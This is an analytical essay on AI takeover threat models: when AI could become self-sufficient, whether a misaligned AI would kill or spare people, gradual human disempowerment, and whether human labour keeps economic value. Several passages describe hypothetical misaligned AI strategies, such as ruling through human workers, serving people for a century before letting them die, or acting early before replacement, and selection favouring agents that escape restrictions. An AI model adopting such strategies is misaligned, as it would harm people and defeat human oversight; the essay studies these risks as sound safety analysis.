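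Newer tests measure what a model can do without a novice carrying out the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test from Sequitur Research in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project by itself, altering the DNA of three harmless organisms and designing a way to check the results. This is closer to RAND's disease scenario than the trial was, because an AI acting alone would need either human helpers or capable robots. But in a simulation no sample gets contaminated and no machine jams, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could run a real laboratory.

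## Would AI need people, or have reason to keep them alive?

An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers it depends on, unless its industry could already run without them. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) offers a way to forecast when that dependence would end. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems that, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots behind them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

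This is a demanding test. Robots would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips from it and build new power stations. AI would need to be doing the essential work already, not just be capable of it. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the power might fail before the AI had built robots to take over. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can.

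An AI that killed everyone before then would also end itself, since nobody would be left to fuel the power stations or replace failed chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. An AI with any long-term goal therefore has a strong reason to keep the people who do this work alive. But this incentive wouldn't restrain an AI that misjudged how much it needed people or that, like some of the Hugging Face agents, placed little value on its own future.

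### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the AI journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and could come much sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

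Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware, as far as he can tell, needed no major breakthrough. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the last 1% would take.

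Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their brains. If she is right, better AI could suddenly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A person can pick up an egg without crushing it because the hand has many touch sensors and can adjust its force finely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that different sensors might make up for this, as radar and lidar make up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

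Factory trials give each side some support. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes 15 humanoids that load parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily. After about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the software and the grip force, the robots succeeded more than 98% of the time. Better control evidently made the same hands more capable, as Cotra would expect. But each robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At a 98% success rate, a robot would also fail about once every half hour, and someone would have to step in. By the same account, humanoids are at least eight years away from doing harder jobs in car making, such as fitting wiring.

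Other trials have been just as narrow. A humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina loaded 90,000 metal parts in eleven months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It worked for about 1,250 hours, less than four hours a day on average, and did the same operation throughout. A different part or an unexpected position can make such robots slow down or stop. *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026) quotes the head of a sewing-equipment company as saying that its humanoids work at 20 to 30% of human efficiency and need different hands for different jobs. These results fit Lee's view better than Cotra's.

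### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Even a good robot would be of little use to a self-sufficient AI in small numbers. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids a year and that output doubles every year. The number of doublings, n, needed to reach 100 million a year is given by:

10,000 × 2ⁿ = 100,000,000

2ⁿ = 10,000, so n ≈ 13.3

Output would reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's production of motor vehicles, after about 13 years. If output doubled every six months, it would take less than seven years.

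Actual output of humanoid robots passed 10,000 some time ago, though estimates differ widely. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year. CGTN (2026) cites a 2025 figure of around 18,000 from the research firm IDC, which made fewer exclusions. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and forecasts over 50,000 for the whole year. A Chinese industry group claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in those six months, but Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the group didn't disclose how it counted.

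If output started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million around 2037. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth close to that pace until 2030, with shipments exceeding 510,000 that year.

Demand for humanoid robots may not keep up with production. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data, and only 13% were for manufacturing. Entertainment and research can't absorb 100 million robots a year, so continued growth depends on robots that are worth their cost at ordinary work. In October 2026 AGIBOT, the largest maker, proposed counting useful work instead of machines. AGIBOT's measure, described in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by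 their efficiency against a benchmark. If the benchmark were a skilled worker, an hour's work by one of ZhaoFeng's robots would count as about 24 minutes.

Lee accepts that manufacturing trends are predictable once they start, but he doesn't think the trend for humanoid robots has started, because none yet matches a person's abilities. Once a prototype does, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He also worries about repairs. Making 100 million robots a year keeps a billion at work if each lasts ten years, but fewer than two million if each has to be replaced after a week, and those would spend much of their time building their own replacements.

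Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, so her forecast doesn't require factories to make 100 million a year. If the yearly doubling continues, factories will have made about six million by the end of 2032, about three years before her ten-year forecast runs out in early 2036. The number of robots is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to her forecast than what each one can do and for how long.

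### Chip factories and distant mines

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that had read every textbook would also lack this knowledge.

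Cotra answers that AI companies could train systems on this work before any catastrophe, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra adds that future AI might learn so efficiently that it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits are so large, because factories have probably automated most of the routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff may not make the machines run faster. Cotra replies that chip makers can't build factories fast enough to meet demand from AI companies, and Collier points out that new factories in the United States struggle to find trained people. These shortages seem a strong enough incentive to automate chip factories, but the incentive is weaker for their thousands of suppliers.

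Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots to do physical work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very wide range of text. She expects robots to gain physical skills in a similar way, but they have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. City News Service estimates that a basic general-purpose model would need tens of millions of hours of real robot activity, and that the usable world supply is about 500,000 hours. This gap could close quickly, since 50,000 robots working 1,000 hours each would generate 50 million hours in a year. However, their owners would have to share the recordings, and the recordings would have to cover varied tasks, because 50 million hours of loading the same part wouldn't teach a robot to repair a pump.

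Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person to do the rest. The remaining work would be scattered around the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and at a mine in Chile, which is why he watches humanoids in particular. If robotics advances rapidly but factories make few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. If the number of humanoids grows rapidly, he will conclude that he was wrong, even if their hands are poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them to use.

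An AI might also bypass robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria already copy themselves this way, but they can't run an AI model or build a power station. Lee grants that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, though he thinks it could take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can assign this route a very low probability, and robot production figures are less useful for judging it than for judging the rest of her forecast.

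### Ruling with human hands

An AI could gain control long before it was self-sufficient if people kept doing the physical work. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. They wouldn't need any expertise, because the AI would supply it. Lee agrees that this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

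Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers the AI would need. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. A rough check supports Lee's order of magnitude for today's economy, since 1% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers is 35 million people. An AI could manage with fewer, because it would need restaurants and schools only for its workers. Cotra guesses today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. Once it reached the thousands, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

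An AI's dependence on human workers would therefore protect the species much better than it would protect most individuals. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of humanity. They would need farmers and doctors, so the total would be higher, but an AI could still keep its chip factories running without most of the world's population. Because the workers could strike or sabotage the machines, an AI that ruled through them would have reason both to treat them tolerably and to replace them.

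### What would it cost to spare people?

Once an AI could sustain itself without people, their survival would depend on its goals. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build another superintelligence, the only thing that could seriously threaten the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. One reader replied that an advanced civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little more than the resources needed to feed that person.

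Both sides largely agree that sparing people would be cheap. The share of the sun's light that reaches the Earth follows from the planet's radius and its distance from the sun, both in kilometres:

(6,371 ÷ 149,600,000)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that collected all the Sun's light except what falls on Earth would give up less than a billionth of the total. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts this figure but denies that it would lead an AI to spare Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that money just because he can afford it.

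Replying to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77, but his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire because he cared what happened to it. So even if keeping people alive took few resources, that would be enough to save them only if the AI's goals gave their survival at least a little weight.

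### Would it care at all?

Christiano thinks an AI might well care slightly about people, because training produces a messy mixture of preferences and people feature heavily in it. He could see the chance being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Soares replies that making an AI care even a little about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. He also warns that an AI might care about something only roughly like people and replace them with a version it preferred, much as people who liked wolves ended up breeding pugs.

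In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely people would be to survive if misaligned AI had already taken over. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, a tiny loss for a project that could last billions of years. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have some small motive to accept the delay, and an 80% chance that this motive would be enough. Together, these estimates give people a roughly 70% chance of surviving the expansion (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

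They could still die in other ways. The AI might kill large numbers in order to win, or have goals that required harming them. Greenblatt's overall estimate is a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and his inputs are guesses. By his estimates, a takeover would probably leave survivors but still be the worst disaster in history.

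Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after an AI takeover is conflict between AI systems. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but in a war it could mean defeat, so each side might strip the Earth as fast as it could. The prospect of many competing AIs is therefore less reassuring than it may sound. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight too, doubting that humanity would passively let industry kill it. Levin predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between.

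### Could people pay their way?

An AI that didn't care about people might still trade with them. People don't trade with ants, but AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* attributes this mainly to the lack of a common language. Ants can do many things that people can't, and both sides would benefit even from a simple agreement that the ants leave the kitchen in return for their lives. AI systems, by contrast, can already talk to people. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would, even when they want completely different things.

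Trade is a good reason to expect restraint from an AI that still needs human workers or fears losing a war, but it becomes a weaker reason as people have less to offer. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and says the remaining ones survive because people like them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, doesn't ensure that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by trade, which would require offering something he wanted and couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere.

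### How the incentive changes over time

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks AI has little reason to get rid of people who are already building its data centres, power stations and chips. He adds that AI would prefer space to a wet planet, though computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, where they can lose heat only by radiation. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, but he describes how a hostile superintelligence might cause one. It would serve people for a hundred years while they built robots that could do everything and forgot how to live without these machines, and only then let the people die.

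Over the next few years, an AI that sought power would have good reason to control people rather than exterminate them, because it couldn't replace human workers. That reason weakens with every job that robots learn to do, and it could disappear within about ten years if Cotra is right or last most of the century if Lee is. It would be difficult for today's systems to wait as Stock's superintelligence does, because developers usually replace a model within a year or two. A model could rely on waiting only if its successors shared its goals. If it expected their goals to differ, it would have a reason to act early, while it still needed people alive to run the power stations.

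## Could people lose control gradually, without any attack?

People could lose control without any AI planning it, through small steps that each seem sensible to whoever takes them. The idea goes back to Samuel Butler, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is its fullest modern statement. The paper argues that even steady progress in AI, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt to seize power, poses a substantial risk of leaving humanity permanently powerless.

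Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest happens because these institutions can't run without people. Factories need workers, armies need soldiers and newspapers need readers, so whoever runs them has a practical reason to keep those people alive, capable and reasonably content. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

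If machines filled those roles better or more cheaply, institutions would lose that practical reason to serve people. People would also have less power to influence institutions deliberately, since a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system in them did exactly what its operators asked.

### The economy

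Companies need people to make things and to buy them. When workers are scarce, employers have to offer better pay or conditions. Workers spend their wages on food, housing and holidays, which gives other companies a reason to supply those things.

AI could break the loop in which people earn wages from companies and spend them on what companies produce. A company that can rent an AI system for less than a salary has less reason to hire, and people without wages have less to spend unless they own assets or receive state support. Companies would then earn more by selling chips, electricity and land to other companies than by selling to people. People would also lose their say over loans and investments if the decisions became too fast or too complicated for them to follow. Shops might stay stocked for a long time even if most of the economy produced things that no person had asked for.

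### The state

Rulers have always needed other people to pay taxes, keep records and carry weapons. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

An automated police force or army might never refuse orders, and software could keep government records. Taxes could come from AI companies' profits, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would then have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. Elections could still take place. In a scenario set around 2049 in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), elected representatives still vote, but they only approve recommendations from algorithms that nobody can understand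 any more.

### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to carry them. A belief that leaves its followers without children, or kills them, dies out unless it continually gains new converts. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. This dependence on people is a crude safeguard, and many harmful beliefs have survived for centuries despite it.

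AI can now write songs and articles, and algorithms already choose much of what people see. If AI systems became an important part of the audience, ideas could spread among them without benefiting people. Even with a human audience, a system that produces a thousand versions of a video and keeps the one people watch longest may find weaknesses in viewers that no human editor would have found. People would still have a culture, probably an abundant one, but they would have less influence over how it shaped their desires.

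### Why noticing may not be enough

People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, and if they won, they would make even more. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why the process would be so hard to resist. They also argue that anyone who refused to replace people would eventually lose out to others who didn't.

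Emergencies can also draw attention away from slow losses. In the 2049 scenario, governments repeatedly rush to help industries that are visibly collapsing, while people's economic role slowly declines in the background. Climate change is a real example of a slow problem. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades, and total emissions have still risen, although many countries have cut theirs, which shows that warnings can have some effect. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* think the time to prepare is now, and one calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

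Many people may also like what they get in return. According to Fakti.bg, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein describes a bargain in which people receive cheap energy, new medicines and endless entertainment but lose their leading role in science, industry and government. He gives Meta's assistant Muse as an example of an early step. It can answer messages and make bookings if users give it access to their email, calendar and bank accounts.

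### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their standard of living while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live, a condition Kulveit and colleagues compare to that of cattle on an industrial farm.

Rising prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income triples while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. Their share of income falls from 100% to 3%, but they are three times richer. Now suppose machine industry needs the same land and energy that people use to grow food, and this competition raises the price of food tenfold relative to everything else. If people spent all their income on food, they could buy only 30% as much as before. They would avoid this if they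 owned enough of the land or if the law reserved it for them, but both protections depend on a state that still enforces their rights.

Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a country that had automated its ministries but could still staff them with people in an emergency would not have permanently lost control.

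### A kettle factory

A made-up kettle manufacturer shows how the steps might fit together. It sells £100 million of kettles a year, spends £50 million on materials and other costs, pays its 1,000 workers £40 million and makes a profit of £10 million. The state takes 30% of wages and 25% of profits:

(0.30 × £40 million) + (0.25 × £10 million) = £14.5 million

About 83% of the state's £14.5 million in tax comes from wages. The company then replaces all its workers with machines and AI services costing £15 million a year, and its profit rises to £35 million. At the old tax rate on profits, the state now gets £8.75 million and has 1,000 unemployed people to support. To recover the full £14.5 million from the company alone, it would have to raise that rate to about 41%, and the company could threaten to move abroad.

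Next, the company lets AI set prices, order parts and choose suppliers, which takes 20,000 decisions a day. A manager who spends two minutes on each decision can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 84 managers. At £60,000 each, they would cost about £5 million a year, or a seventh of the profit. A rival that doesn't check can undercut the company, so the company drops the checks too.

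A data-centre builder then offers more for cooling equipment than households pay for kettles, and the AI recommends making that instead. The shareholders agree because they want the dividend, and nobody involved is trying to take power from anyone. The shareholders can still dismiss the AI, but no one left on the staff knows how to run the company. The state could intervene, but firms like this one now pay most of its taxes.

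The story depends heavily on a rival that skips human review. If the law required review at every company, domestic rivals would face the same cost, and the state could tax imports from countries without such a law. The £5 million is also the cost of checking everything. A company could check a random sample and the largest orders for much less, but sampling would catch individual mistakes more easily than a slow change in the factory's purpose.

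### Selection and accumulated damage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that customers prefer. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain influence and escape restrictions, regardless of what their developers want.

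A small advantage would be enough for pushy AI agents to become the majority. Suppose that 1% of the agents in use are slightly pushier than the rest and get better results, so their numbers grow 20% relative to the others each quarter. They would outnumber the others after a little over six years (1.2²⁵ is roughly 95, and the others start with a 99-to-1 lead). But people choose which agents to use, and they can choose obedient ones. Pushy agents would stop spreading if customers were liable for the damage the agents did, so the argument is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

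The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow danger, which she calls accumulative risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms involved: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they would weaken it until a shock it could once have absorbed caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Her scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they may work very efficiently without serving people.

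### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Oil and gas exports pay for most of Kuwait's budget, and Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many think that rulers who don't need taxes feel less pressure to share power. In Equatorial Guinea, large oil revenues from the 1990s onwards brought little benefit to most of the population, and the same president has ruled since 1979.

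Norway is a counterexample to the claim that oil wealth weakens democracy. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Researchers also disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back to 1800, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Norway's example suggests that a country with strong institutions could keep control of its AI wealth if it established public claims on that wealth early.

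Defenders of the theory can reply that oil replaces only taxpayers. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and even a dictator needs loyal guards. AI might replace all of these people, so in this respect the problem would probably be worse than it is in oil states.

Oil states also show that being needed doesn't guarantee influence. Qatar couldn't function without its foreign workers, who make up most of the population, but they can't vote. People can also be treated well without being needed. Retired people in democracies do little paid work but still get pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people have parents and expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that being needed gives people bargaining power is therefore better supported than their suggestion that fair treatment can't last without it.

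### Would society just watch?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh underestimate how strongly people would react. He argues that their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down. He says they extend today's trends while assuming that attitudes stay much the same, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

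Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Opposition to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on its use. He adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people displaced by it. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

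Such conflict could begin before AI is capable enough to displace most people. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. That reaction could then prevent the disempowerment people had predicted.

This is a serious objection to any claim that the process is inevitable or would go smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect. Later workers' movements won much more by withholding labour that factory owners needed. The Hollywood writers had the same advantage in 2023 because the studios couldn't yet make good television without them. If AI could do the work, a strike would cost the studios nothing. Judging by these cases, resistance has its best chance while people are still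 hard to replace.

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt because they assume AI-strengthened security forces would contain it. That may be true of a dictatorship with automated police, but it doesn't explain why a democracy would let the situation reach that point. Their claim that those who resist will be displaced also needs qualifying. French employees work considerably fewer hours than American ones, which somewhat reduces France's output, but France still governs itself. A country could likewise accept slower growth to keep people in charge, provided it didn't fall so far behind that a rival could dominate it militarily.

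### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect the economy to take decades to absorb it. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings, and the change took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI. On this view, most future jobs would resemble those of the kettle company's 84 managers.

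Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, agrees that AI's unreliability is a safeguard for now, but he worries about how people will make it reliable. Waymo's driverless taxis started in sunny suburbs of Phoenix with new roads laid out in a grid. By June 2026 they had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. Skorburg expects most other ways of making AI reliable to involve rebuilding human work to suit the machines, and this worries him more than an AI rebellion.

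Slow adoption gives people time to pass laws and correct mistakes, but it doesn't refute the theory of gradual disempowerment, which could take forty years as easily as ten. Narayanan and Kapoor's more important claim is that people will keep control as AI spreads. That depends on whether the people who check AI's work continue to understand it and can reject it, or end up approving whatever the AI produces. Rebuilding workplaces around AI makes approval without real checking more likely, since people would struggle to take over again in a warehouse designed for robots.

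### Could aligned AI protect people?

Most critics of the theory accept that AI may do nearly all the work but think people could still direct it. Everyone might have an AI adviser that understood the law, followed politics and warned them when a policy would hurt them. Company directors would want AI systems that told them the truth, and voters who heard of a danger could vote to prevent it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people's preferences will decide what culture gets made if people still have much more money than AI systems do. People who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, so others will avoid copying them. On this view, power may become concentrated among a few people, but humanity as a whole won't lose it.

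*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states coordinate much better than individuals. If everyone gets a better adviser, large organisations get better ones too and can combine them more effectively, so individuals may still lose power. People would also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. Even a perfectly obedient assistant can work against other people without meaning to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

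Defenders also doubt that people with formal authority would keep real power. British governments act in the name of the King, but he doesn't decide what they do. Shareholders and voters could end up in a similar position, especially if institutions used AI that served the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. Critics can answer that monarchs lost power over centuries of open conflict to other people who wanted it, whereas an obedient AI system wouldn't seek power.

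The argument about advisers is convincing when applied to people who already have some power. Advisers could help a voter discover that a law was harmful, but it is less clear how voters could get the law changed once the state no longer needed their taxes or labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests measures that voters could choose while they still have influence, such as keeping AI out of critical sectors, or licensing AI-run companies and letting them grow only as they earn trust.

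### Attempts to measure it

Nobody has yet measured whether humanity as a whole is losing control. The largest relevant study looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

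Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. In some cases, Claude wrote out romantic messages in full over 50 to 100 exchanges, and users apparently sent them with few changes. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

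Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data for this trend come only from conversations where users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users also rated moderate and severe cases more favorably than average, which is worrying because developers use such ratings in training. The AI's classifications were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, which makes this a fairly lenient test.

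The study suggests a link to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which two of its researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those people win because they are faster, but their work reflects the AI's judgments more than their own, important work could stop expressing human values while people are still doing it. The December data can't show whether this is happening, because a single conversation reveals little about who wins a contract or writes a law.

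*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for whole countries or regions. It would combine four scores: how much popular culture people make, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture remains compared with human culture. The index is a weighted average:

index = (w₁ × production) + (w₂ × selection) + (w₃ × participation) + (w₄ × diversity)

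The weights add up to 1, and each jurisdiction would set its own. But an average can hide the most important number. With equal weights and scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, a country would get a respectable 0.6, even though algorithms chose nearly everything its people saw.

Duvenaud has also described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people are losing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a problem for any such index, which is that the amount of AI people use doesn't show whether it makes them weaker or stronger. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have lost control of her work, or she may be getting twice as much of what she wants. *A few quick thoughts* suggests adding interviews and other social research. A more direct test would be whether people can still take over the work from AI. Just as hospitals practise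 for power cuts, a ministry could try to run for a week without its AI systems.

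## Would human work still have economic value?

Economists usually answer the fear of mass unemployment with history. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, but the shift didn't cause mass unemployment. Machines made food cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and providing those things created jobs. EPI, an American think tank that studies workers' pay, concludes that technological change has generally been good for the US working class as a whole, even though most people's wages have grown slowly since 1979. A study by Huben Liu and colleagues, whose abstract is reprinted in Lewis's *Real Work* (2025), found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that paid more and needed more education.

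This worked because people could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. A tractor can replace a ploughman, but it can't keep the farm's accounts. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that labour became the bottleneck in the industrial age, which raised the average return to work about twentyfold above subsistence, and that labour would lose this role once machines could do any job. Business Today reports that Lin, an Anthropic researcher, fears people will move to new occupations only for AI to take over those too, until they become "permanently unemployable". He expects physical work to last longer, because replacing it would take billions of robots.

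Comparative advantage seems to offer an answer even then, because it doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything.

### Ten cents an hour

Suppose an AI system and a person can both write reports and repair appliances:

| One hour of work by | Reports | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | 100 | 20 |
| A person | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one repair it could write five reports, while the person could write only one in the time they take. The person should therefore do repairs. If they spend 20 hours on them, they write 20 fewer reports, but the AI saves an hour and writes 100 more. Together they produce 80 extra reports and the same number of repairs.

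The person's pay is less encouraging. An hour of their repairs replaces a twentieth of an hour of the AI's time, or three minutes. If an AI-hour costs $2, the most that anyone would pay for the person's hour is:

$2 ÷ 20 = $0.10

If an AI does in one hour what takes a person 20 hours, and an hour of AI work costs $2, the person can charge at most 10 cents an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day. At any higher price, the customer would use the AI. For the person to earn $15 an hour, an hour of AI work would have to cost $300.

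The ten cents a person earns for an hour of repairs might buy more than it does today. A report now costs two cents, so an hour's pay buys five, compared with one without the AI. If everything people needed became cheaper in the same way, the person would be better off. But food and housing need land, which AI can't make more of so easily. If a loaf of bread still cost $2, it would take 20 hours of repairs to buy one. People would still trade with AI, but they might not earn enough to live on.

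### What could keep pay higher

Scarce computing power would help human work keep its value. If the owners of AI systems could earn $300 an hour by having them design medicines, they wouldn't use them to mend toasters for $2, and a person could charge up to $15 for the repair. However, those earnings would give companies a strong reason to make more chips and build more power stations, so people's pay would stay high only while the supply of computing power couldn't catch up with demand.

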